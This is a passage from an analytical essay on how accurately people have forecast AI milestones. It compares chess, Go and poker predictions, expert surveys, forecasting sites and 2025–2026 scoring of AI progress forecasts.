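For Go, that measure is strength against the best humans. Christiano has the stronger case about when programs reached that level, because the date was close to the long-run trend. Yudkowsky is right that the public programs of 2015 gave little warning and that the lead soon became large. Christiano's rule also has a practical weakness, because forecasters can apply it only if they know how hard people are trying and who is about to start.

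### When old failures lose their force

When improvement is steady, the remaining gap matters more than the number of failures. Suppose the best chess program is 400 rating points below the champion and programs gain 50 points a year. Programs should draw level in about eight years, whether they have lost three annual matches or thirty. Laplace's rule, which uses only the count of failures, would give a 67 percent chance of success within eight years after three losses and 21 percent after thirty. If the trend is reliable, there is no reason for the forecasts to differ that much.

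The count of failures becomes more useful when progress stalls, as it nearly did in Go after 2012. A forecaster then has to judge whether the method has reached its limit or progress has only paused. Faster hardware is one reason to expect some recovery, if the method can use it, as Monte Carlo tree search could.

A large new entrant changes the calculation more abruptly. In the earlier example of ten doublings of effort, the first five had failed after 32 units, and each of the remaining five had a 20 percent chance of success. Small teams adding one unit a year would need 32 years for the next doubling. If a company adds 224 units in two years, total effort rises to 256 units. That is three more doublings, so the chance of success within those two years is 60 percent.

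All the earlier failures happened below 32 units, so they rule out only the easier versions of the problem, whether the small teams spent their 32 units on ten attempts or a hundred. A new method has a similar effect to a large entrant if the earlier attempts did not test it, and in Go the two arrived together.

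## Do practitioners mistake the limits of their method for the limits of the problem?

After AlphaGo, many earlier doubts about computer Go looked like doubts about a particular kind of program. This may be a general pattern, in which practitioners know what their own method cannot do, conclude that the goal is far off, and then see somebody reach it another way. We can test this hypothesis in two ways. If it is right, practitioners who forecast a late date should explain it by naming an obstacle that their current method faces and another method might avoid. Their forecasts should also be least accurate where a different method succeeded, because knowing a method's limits should help them predict when that same method will succeed.

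### Levy's argument about Go

David Levy's forecast of a champion Go program in about 2035 shows the pattern most clearly. In his HuffPost UK article he gave two reasons for expecting slow progress. A Go player has 361 possible first moves and a chess player only 20, so a Go program cannot look nearly as far ahead. And strong players often explain an advantage by saying that one side has "better shape", which they can recognize but cannot define or measure. We can set out the argument as four premises:

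1. Search alone will not take a program to champion level, so the program must also judge positions well.
2. A program can judge positions well only if programmers write the knowledge into it.
3. Programmers can write down only what strong players are able to tell them.
4. Strong players cannot say what makes a Go position good.

The fourth premise was true, and AlphaGo didn't change that. The mistake is in the second and third, which together assume that an expert has to spell out the knowledge.

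AlphaGo's builders got around this by using game records. A record shows what a strong player did in a position, even if the player could never explain why. If the policy network gave the expert's move a probability of only 5 percent, the computer adjusted the network slightly to make that move, and similar moves in similar positions, more likely. After millions of corrections the network tended to choose moves with good shape, although nobody had defined shape for it. The value network needed even less from experts, because it learned from the results of games the program had played against itself.

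Levy could have found the gap in his argument long before 2016. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned to judge backgammon positions by playing itself. Starting in 2006, Monte Carlo tree search brought Go programs to within four stones of professionals without an expert having to explain what makes a position good. Levy writes that he had been giving people 2035 as his forecast since 1994, so he apparently kept the same date while programs gained five stones in a way his argument did not allow for.

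The argument is also a reason to expect slow progress, but it does not specify how slow, so it supports 2035 no better than 2025 or 2060.

Still, Levy had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. Someone who accurately describes the weaknesses of the current method will usually be right about the next few years. Levy himself attributed his later error to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would decide to work on Go. He could not have learned that by studying Go programs.

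### Hsu's Go machine

In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (October 2007), Deep Blue's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote that a champion-level Go machine "can be built within 10 years" by brute force, as in chess. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about eight and a half years later, and beat Ke Jie five months before Hsu's ten years were up, but it did not win by brute force.

Hsu supported the forecast with a calculation. A Go player has about 200 choices per turn, but standard pruning cuts the number a program must consider to roughly the square root, or 14. With null-move pruning, a newer technique, the program tests what happens if one side passes, and skips the branch if that side is still doing well. Hsu thought this would reduce the 14 to about its square root, just under 4. Deep Blue, without null-move pruning, had to consider about 6 moves per turn in chess. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could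 therefore look 12 plies ahead in Go.

Scoring the final positions was harder. To find out which stones were safe from capture, the machine might have to search another 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions for each one it scored. Hsu therefore wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected that speed to come from three improvements of about a hundredfold each: a modern chip, 480 copies of it working together, and ten more years of progress in chip-making.

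The weak point was the figure of 1,000,000. A typical game may have more than ten groups of stones in danger at once, and the fate of one can affect the others. Hsu acknowledged that in the worst case the figure would become a million to the tenth power. He hoped to avoid that by storing and reusing the result of each local fight. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a Numenware blog post from the time, objected that working out which stones will live is about as hard as playing the whole game, and that Monte Carlo methods were much more promising.

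Silver and Hassabis also thought brute force had no chance in Go. Nobody built Hsu's machine to test that view, but AlphaGo succeeded with less search, examining thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

We can score Hsu's date and method separately with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Hsu gave no probability, but suppose he meant 70 percent for both. His forecast that a champion-level machine would exist by October 2017 then scores 0.3², or 0.09, which is good. His forecast that brute force would have produced one by then scores 0.7², or 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 percent.

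Hsu's forecast was a good guide to when a computer champion might appear, but anyone who used it to decide which research to fund would have backed the wrong project.

Hsu also deserves some credit for his reasoning. He complained that the leading Go programmers belittled brute force just as chess programmers had forty years earlier, and he was right that whole-board search and much faster hardware would matter, since AlphaGo used both. But no one found the fast way to score positions by search that his forecast most needed. Levy deserves more credit for his chess forecast than Hsu does for his Go forecast, because the steady improvement Levy extrapolated did produce the win.

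Schaeffer and colleagues made a milder version of the same mistake in July 2014, when they expected programmers to master Go by refining Monte Carlo tree search. They had concluded that it was best to skip evaluating positions entirely. AlphaGo kept the tree search but brought back evaluation with its value network.

### Do people judge difficulty by the tools they have?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the hypothesis into a general argument about experts. He thought that leading AI researchers who called AGI decades away were estimating how long it would take them with their present tools. In his view, the difficulty of their daily work made AGI feel remote, and they did not picture how much easier that work would become. As a rough guide, he suggested that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

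He also argued that not knowing how to solve a problem feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. If that is right, practitioners saying "decades away" is almost no evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of success within five years, and practitioners would say "decades" 90 percent of the time if success were that close and 95 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing them say it should lower the forecast only to 9.5 percent. If practitioners would recognize imminent success half the time, and so say "decades" only 50 percent of the time when it was close, hearing them say it should lower the forecast to 5.5 percent.

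So we need to know how often practitioners foresee success. Yudkowsky's main examples were the Wright brothers and the physicist Enrico Fermi, and both fit his argument less well than they first appear to.

Yudkowsky wrote that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before the first powered flight, that flight was fifty years away. Aviation Quotations' *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the remark to a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, so he was recalling it seven years later and may have embellished it. The brothers' biographer, Fred C. Kelly, reports that Wilbur said on the way home from the 1901 experiments that man would not fly in a thousand years.

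Whatever Wilbur's exact words were, he was disappointed. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights describe their 1901 experiments as "far from encouraging" because their glider lifted much less than they had calculated. But they soon began to doubt the published air pressure tables on which everyone had based their designs. They discarded the tables, measured nearly 50 wing shapes themselves, and made about a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902. According to Kelly, Orville later said that finding the earlier work unreliable had been encouraging, because it meant that more knowledge was needed, not that flight was impossible. If Wilbur did mistake the limits of the method for the limits of the problem, he did so only briefly.

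A letter from Wilbur Wright is better evidence of pessimism because he wrote it at the time. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, dated January 1908, he held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Later that month, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. French builders knew something of the Wrights' work, so Farman's success was not wholly independent, but Wilbur had clearly underestimated his rivals.

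Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. The figure comes from Leo Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, which say that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, said 10 percent. A chain reaction is possible only if a uranium nucleus split by a neutron releases enough neutrons to split others. Physicists had learned of fission only weeks before this conversation, and nobody at Columbia University, where Fermi worked, had yet measured whether it released any neutrons.

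Fermi was then preparing an experiment to test this. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon, and Fermi's experiment soon did too. Fermi had been guessing at an unmeasured number, with no long record of failure to overinterpret. He later recalled that a slightly higher or lower value might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. A single event that happens after someone gives it a 10 percent chance is not evidence of bias. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later put nuclear power fifty years away, but he admitted he had lost the source.

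Szilard, usually remembered for his foresight, is a better example of the hypothesis. He had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and spent years looking for an element that could sustain one. In 1938 his experiments ruled out indium, one of his candidates. He gave up, although his failure with indium had no bearing on uranium, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the evidence that uranium splits. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled the withdrawal.

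Yudkowsky also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who he said had dismissed energy from fission as "moonshine" in 1933. Nobody knew about fission until more than five years later. Rutherford was discussing machines that fired protons at atoms. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reproduces his full sentence, which applies only to "the means at present at our disposal" and to the knowledge of the time.

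Rutherford was right about those machines. Only about one proton in 100 million split a lithium nucleus, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. If each proton needed one million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. In 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them using little energy. He distinguished the limits of the method from the limits of the problem, though people who quote only "moonshine" make it look as if he didn't.

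### Clarke's elderly scientists

The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed a law based on such stories in 1962. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible.

The history of atomic energy seems to confirm this, but atomic energy turned out to be possible, so everyone who said it was possible was right, whatever their age. Albert Einstein was 55 when he wrongly called attempts to release the energy fruitless, and the British physicist Oliver Lodge was in his late sixties when he rightly looked forward to a clean fuel from the atom. But Rabi was only 35 when he agreed with Rutherford in 1933.

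A fair test of Clarke's law would have to include things scientists called impossible that never happened. The Wrights recalled that by 1900 the public classed believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion, and someone who trusted Clarke's law might have backed both flight and perpetual motion.

Clarke's law also doesn't help predict when something will happen. In 1924, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said that people would release usable energy from atoms, but only after travelling to the moon. In 1942, Fermi's team achieved a nuclear chain reaction, 27 years before the first moon landing.

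### Sutton and Dreyfus

Forecasts may also be too late because researchers underestimate what more computing power will do. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that most AI researchers have worked as if the power available to them were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more power becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake methods built on human knowledge. Researchers also become attached to one approach. Sutton recalls that most chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching.

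This fits Levy's 1989 chess forecast, because he thought programs would need much more knowledge to beat the champion. It fits Robert Hyatt's forecast less well, because he knew how fast Deep Blue would be and still thought its evaluation of positions would hold it back.

Sutton's rule would also have been hard to use in advance. In 2007 a forecaster could have applied it to Hsu's brute force, Monte Carlo tree search or neural networks, since all three improve with more computing power. Handcrafted knowledge also sometimes wins, as in Arimaa, where SHARP succeeded with an evaluation function that its author had tuned by hand. Sutton gives a good reason to distrust any forecast that holds hardware constant, but forecasters cannot use his rule to find a better date.

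The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned about the opposite error in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He described a recurring pattern in which researchers had an early success, made grand claims for it, and then ran into unexpected difficulties. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge this analysis remarkably perceptive for an outsider. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and foresaw how much trouble the ambiguity of language would cause.

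In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the organizers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The organizers included some of the most accomplished people in computing. One had helped design the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, which had about nine kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organizers were used to solving hard problems with simple formal models and assumed the remaining problems were of the same kind.

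Success with a method can mislead people as badly as failure can. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected too much from an early improvement in chess search, and Hsu expected a method that had worked in chess to work in Go.

Dreyfus then went too far himself. He wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that researchers would eventually have to consider machines that were not digital. The obstacles he described were mostly problems for the hand-written programs of the day, and researchers later overcame many of them on digital computers with other methods. Dreyfus had never built such programs, so people who are not practitioners can also mistake the limits of a method for the limits of the problem.

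### Plans and obstacles

In a review that Armstrong and colleagues summarize, the psychologist James Shanteau found that the nature of the task matters most to how well experts judge. They do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback, and badly on unique tasks with little or no feedback.

A Go programmer learns at every tournament how well changes to the program worked, but learns only once how long it takes for a machine to beat the champion. We should therefore expect practitioners to predict their own program's results next year fairly well, but to be much worse at predicting when someone will succeed with a different method.

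Yudkowsky described a conference panel that illustrates the difference. Most of the famous AI researchers on it had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, and they sounded much less sure of themselves.

When people forecast their own projects, though, they are usually too optimistic. In a 1994 study that Armstrong and colleagues cite, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. People imagine their plan going well and pay too little attention to how long similar projects have taken. The usual remedy is the outside view, which means starting from the record of those similar projects.

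In 1990, Hsu's team had a plan for a faster chess machine and gave a date that was five years too early. In 1993, Hyatt faced an obstacle he could not remove and gave a date that was at least thirteen years too late. They all reasoned from their own work. People with a plan tend to overlook delays, and people who are stuck tend to overlook ways around the obstacle.

### Is the bias systematic?

The table covers forecasts from earlier in this history that gave both a date and a reason. The errors are relative to Deep Blue's win in 1997 and AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016.

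| Forecast | Main reason | How the win came | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess, 1958 | Success in skipping useless branches | Much faster search | 29 years early |
| Thompson, chess, 1981 | Brute force had hit a "brick wall" | Much faster search | 9–14 years late |
| Levy, chess, 1989 | Programs needed more knowledge | Much faster search | 17 years late |
| Hsu's team, chess, 1990 | Their planned machine would be fast enough | A slower version of that machine | 5 years early |
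| Hyatt, chess, 1993 | Programs misjudged passed pawns | Much faster search | 13–23 years late |
| Levy, Go, from 1994 | Experts could not explain their knowledge | Neural networks with tree search | 19 years late |
| Hsu, Go, 2007 | Brute force would be fast enough | Neural networks with tree search | None |

All four late forecasts rested on a weakness of current programs, as the hypothesis predicts. This supports it only weakly, because nobody can describe the weaknesses of programs that do not exist yet. The forecasts that were early or on time also rested on a current method.

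The other prediction fails, because forecasting errors were no larger in Go, where the method changed, than in chess, where it did not. Hiroshi Yamashita's trend-based 2011 forecast for Go was only a year too early, while Rémi Coulom's guess was eight or nine years too late.

The chess pessimists misjudged their method rather than mistaking its limits for the limits of the problem. The method was strong enough to win despite the weaknesses they described. Chinook's developers were more accurate when they wrote that brute force alone would not be enough in checkers, and they combined it with other techniques.

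Levy's 2035 forecast is the only one in the table that fits the whole hypothesis, though he was hardly a Go practitioner. He mentions having worked on chess, bridge, Scrabble, backgammon and poker, but not Go. Bruno Bouzy and Tristan Cazenave, who wrote Go programs, also doubted the standard methods, but they took this as a reason to look for new ones.

Hindsight also affects which examples people remember. Levy's argument is famous because AlphaGo refuted it, while people who correctly said that bridge or football programs had a long way to go got little attention. Badash and colleagues found that the decades before fission had optimists such as Frederick Soddy and Frédéric Joliot-Curie as well as doubters such as Einstein and Niels Bohr, so a writer can find support in that period for almost any lesson. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a later book that Yudkowsky co-wrote,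 repeats Fermi's 10 percent.

Choosing forecasts made just before a breakthrough distorts the evidence further. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect, before every roll, to need twenty more on average. If we looked only at the forecast before the final roll, we would wrongly conclude that the person was a pessimist.

Forecasts collected before the outcome was known are better evidence. For games, the best set is the 1989 Edmonton survey on chess. Among respondents who gave a date, the average and median dates were both too late for Deep Blue's win but too early for the 2006 rating milestone, so the survey shows no clear bias in either direction.

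## Do practitioners forecast better than outsiders, surveys and trend lines?

The Edmonton survey covered only one game. To compare forecasts across games and decades, we can divide the number of years a forecaster predicted by the number it actually took. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right, 0.5 means success took twice as long as predicted, and 2 means it took half as long. We date success to Kasparov's defeat in chess in 1997, Lee Sedol's in Go in 2016 and Libratus's win in poker in 2017. Coulom's forecast was about beating any Go professional, so for him we use Fan Hui's defeat instead.

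| Forecast | Type | Years predicted | Years taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess, 1958 | Builders | 10 | 39 | 0.3 |
| Thompson, chess, 1981 | Builder | 25–30 | 15.5 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Newborn, chess, 1982 | Builder | 5 | 15 | 0.3 |
| The Spracklens, chess, 1982 | Builders | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Levy's curve, chess, 1986 | Trend line | 8 or 11 | 11 | 0.7 or 1.0 |
| Berliner, chess, 1989 | Builder | 3 | 8 | 0.4 |
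| Edmonton median, chess, 1989 | Survey | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Levy's guess, chess, 1989 | Player | 25 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Hsu's team, chess, 1990 | Builders | 2 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Larsen, chess, 1993 | Player | 20 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Hyatt, chess, 1993 | Builder | 17–27 | 4.2 | 4.0–6.4 |
| Marsland, chess, 1996 | Builder | 5–10 | 1.25 | 4–8 |
| Levy, Go, 1994 | Outsider | 41 | 22 | 1.9 |
| Hut, Go, 1997 | Outsider | 100 or more | 19 | over 5 |
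| Online betting game, Go, 1997 | Outsiders | 17 | 19 | 0.9 |
| Hsu, Go, 2007 | Builder (chess) | 10 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Yamashita, Go, 2011 | Trend line | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Coulom, Go, 2014 | Builder | 10 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Bowling, poker, 2015 | Builder | 1–3 | 1.7 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Spice and Watts, poker, 2015 | Trend line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Builders made eleven of these forecasts. Four were much too early, three overestimated the wait by at least a factor of four, and four were within a factor of two. Their median ratio is about 1.2, so as a group they showed no clear bias toward early or late dates, but most of the forecasts were far off.

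Large misses do not prove bad judgment. If the annual chance of success is constant and a forecaster correctly names m, the number of years within which success has an even chance, then the probability of success within t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/m). Success has a 29 percent chance of taking less than half the predicted time and a 25 percent chance of taking more than double it. A perfect forecaster would therefore miss by more than a factor of two 54 percent of the time, or about six times in eleven, compared with the builders' seven. This is too low a standard for the chess forecasters, because steadily rising ratings gave them more information than a constant annual chance would.

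The three trend lines were all within a factor of two, and none was too late. But there are only three, and each came from a period of steady progress, Yamashita's just before progress in Go stalled. The sample is also hand-picked, and a forecast made just before the event can hardly have a low ratio. Marsland spoke fifteen months before Kasparov lost, so even a forecast of "three years" would have had a ratio of 2.4.

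Brundage found some support for trend lines when he scored his own AI forecasts for 2017. His overall Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50 percent. The three forecasts in which he extended a curve of Atari scores averaged 0.12. Two others, on speech recognition and on transferring skills between tasks, averaged about 0.43. He thought he had relied too much on one optimistic expert for the speech forecast and on the field's popularity for the transfer forecast.

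### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A larger collection of predictions reduces the problem of hand-picking, although the event being predicted is vaguer. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

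The experts often disagreed by fifty years. About a third of them (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their deaths. They rejected the theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

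They concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts added any value, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies. Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so the forecasts could not be scored, and two groups can favour the same waiting times even if one is better at judging which problems are close to being solved. The forecasts were also not independent. In one collection of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The disagreement among forecasts is more informative, because dates fifty years apart cannot all be nearly right.

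Armstrong and Sotala attributed poor predictions of human-level AI more to the task than to the forecasters. Shanteau found that repetition and quick feedback help experts judge well. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive offers almost none of either, unlike forecasting next year's chess ratings.

They also distinguished "grind", which is progress that comes from enough work and money, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. People can often predict grind fairly well, especially if they are not working on the project themselves. The game forecasts do not clearly fit this pattern. Deep Blue was mostly grind and AlphaGo needed more new ideas, yet only four of the twelve chess forecasts in the table were within a factor of two, compared with four of the six Go forecasts.

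### What AI researchers expected in games

Researchers can use a survey to ask many people the same precise question before anyone knows the answer. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. That was 21 percent of the people they contacted. The survey ran in May and June 2016, soon after Lee Sedol's defeat, and covered 32 milestones. Seven of these were in games, and 24 to 44 people answered each game question.

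In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared these forecasts and those from a repeat survey in 2022 with what had happened. The table gives the combined medians from the 2016 paper, Alexander's figures for 2022, and his verdicts.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | No |
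| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | Yes, in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | 2025 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | 2027 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2027 | No |
| Match a novice at a random new game within ten minutes | 2029 | 2032 | No |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many training games | 2034 | 2032 | No |

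The poker forecast was very accurate, since Pluribus beat professionals in 2019. Researchers expected the milestone for Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers of blocks, to be met first, but it was still unmet seven years later. AlphaStar's high ranking in 2019 did not count as meeting the StarCraft milestone because the program had not beaten the very best players. One of the Atari verdicts is debatable because DeepMind reported in 2020 that its program Agent57 had passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. If that result counts, the forecast was five years too late.

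The Go question was about when a program could win with as little practice as a person. AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. It was therefore reasonable to ask researchers about this harder version of the goal even after AlphaGo had won.

### Correcting Alexander's score

Alexander reported that the 2016 researchers had expected six of the 32 milestones too early and six too late, with no consistent bias. He was especially impressed that they had forecast 2023 for writing a good high-school history essay, the year he credited AI with doing it. But the paper's combined forecast for the essay was 2026. At least seven of the eleven milestones that Alexander counted as reached came about two years or more before the paper's combined medians. One of his tables also lists transcribing speech and reconstructing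 a scene from video as reached, while another does not.

He judged the 2022 forecasts far worse, with nine milestones arriving early and none late. Any errors had to be in that direction, because none of the 32 median dates was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The 2016 forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a milestone forecast for 2030 could already count as early but not yet as late.

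The size of the 2022 errors is harder to excuse. Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the researchers' 90 percent ranges. Three had already been reached before the survey, yet the median researcher predicted poker for 2027 and the other two for 2025. Respondents may have assumed that the survey only asked about milestones not yet reached. But that would not explain the errors on five more milestones, which ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed and which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

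Alexander suggested that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. If so, the predicted dates should have moved six years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The median shift was three years, about halfway between no change and what his suggestion predicts. Giving the same number each time would not have made researchers' forecasts much less accurate when progress was slow.

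Most of the surveyed researchers worked in universities, and probably few were building a poker program or a system like ChatGPT, so they were not practitioners in the strict sense either. Their poor results in 2022 are better evidence about AI researchers in general than about the people closest to each milestone.

### How much the wording matters

The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Other researchers, asked when machines could do every occupation, gave an even chance within 122 years. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 77-year gap probably comes from the wording or from uncertainty about what the questions meant.

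Researchers' forecasts differed even when the same question was asked in two forms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that asked when machines would be better than people at every task. Answers to the form that asked for the year by which this had a 50 percent chance of happening put it 17 years away, while answers to the form that asked for the probability by a given future year implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also choose what kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

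| Survey year | Even chance of machines better at every task | Even chance of every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019 that gave 2060 for a similar goal. The date hardly moved for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. The sample had grown from two conferences to six, but that probably doesn't explain the shift, because people from the original two gave similar answers in 2023. Forecasts for individual milestones changed much less. Among the 32 milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year.

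Different kinds of researcher gave similar forecasts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, expected specialists in AI and robotics to be more cautious than people working on general intelligence, but the AI experts' median was 2061 and the roboticists' 2065, close to the dates from the 2016 survey. Forecasts varied more by where researchers had studied. In 2016, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Neither experience nor citation counts predicted the answers.

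### Forecasters before the Lee Sedol match

Practised forecasters might do better than researchers because they get regular feedback. AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol is a small test of this. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 percent chance of winning, and users of Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64 percent. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks.

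Eliezer Yudkowsky later remembered superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, giving AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance of winning. The sites' overall figures do not support this, but neither site was open only to superforecasters, so he may have remembered a particular group or person. A forecast of 65 percent earns a Brier score of 0.12, while one of 20 percent earns 0.64, which is much worse.

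By then forecasters knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui 5–0. That result seems to have surprised many of them when it was announced in January, so the match odds show how well they used strong new evidence, not that they had predicted it.

Metaculus has since built a longer record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on all the questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. Alexander described the second margin as about half the first, but it is 70 percent of it. This is useful evidence that informed people can improve on a rule that mainly counts past failures, but it does not show that they can forecast distant goals. Over about three years, the site's forecast date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google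 published a larger language model.

### Superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with AI experts. Superforecasters gave a probability of about 2 percent that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI experts gave about 9 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

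Both the experts and the superforecasters were badly surprised, but the experts less so. Based on this question alone, someone who had been equally confident in the two groups should have become about four times as confident in the experts as in the superforecasters. But one question is a weak basis for ranking them, and a group that knows little about AI might do better on questions about AI's economic effects.

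The institute's newer panel regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the experts' forecasts were far more cautious than AI company heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence. *Introducing LEAP*, an online summary, reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and 28 percent of slow progress. A reader who checked the full report objected that the summary had misreported the answers, so these figures deserve little weight.

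In October 2026 Todd, a member of that panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
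|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

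Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most people's but still far too low. He gave two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated each percentage point as the same amount of progress, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent.

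Todd's scoring shares a flaw with Alexander's. In October 2026, a forecast for December could already have proved too low, but one that looked too high could still come true. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. But the timing of his count doesn't explain scores of 94 percent against a forecast of 32 percent with three months left. Most forecasters had also correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by then.

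Some forecasters outside the companies were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described superhuman AI arriving within about three years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75 percent. A pace of 65 percent corresponds to a ratio of 0.65 in the games table, meaning that a change they expected in twelve months took about eighteen. The scenario described the path they thought most likely, not the date by which they gave success an even chance, so its dates should have been somewhat early.

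Company leaders made a similar error. Todd suggests that whatever they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months. The ratio of forecast time to actual time was therefore between about 0.3 and 1, a range that includes the errors of Berliner and of Hsu's team in chess. The delays were short because the forecasts covered only six months. A ten-year forecast with the same proportional error could be off by twenty years.

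### Does the direction of error depend on the era?

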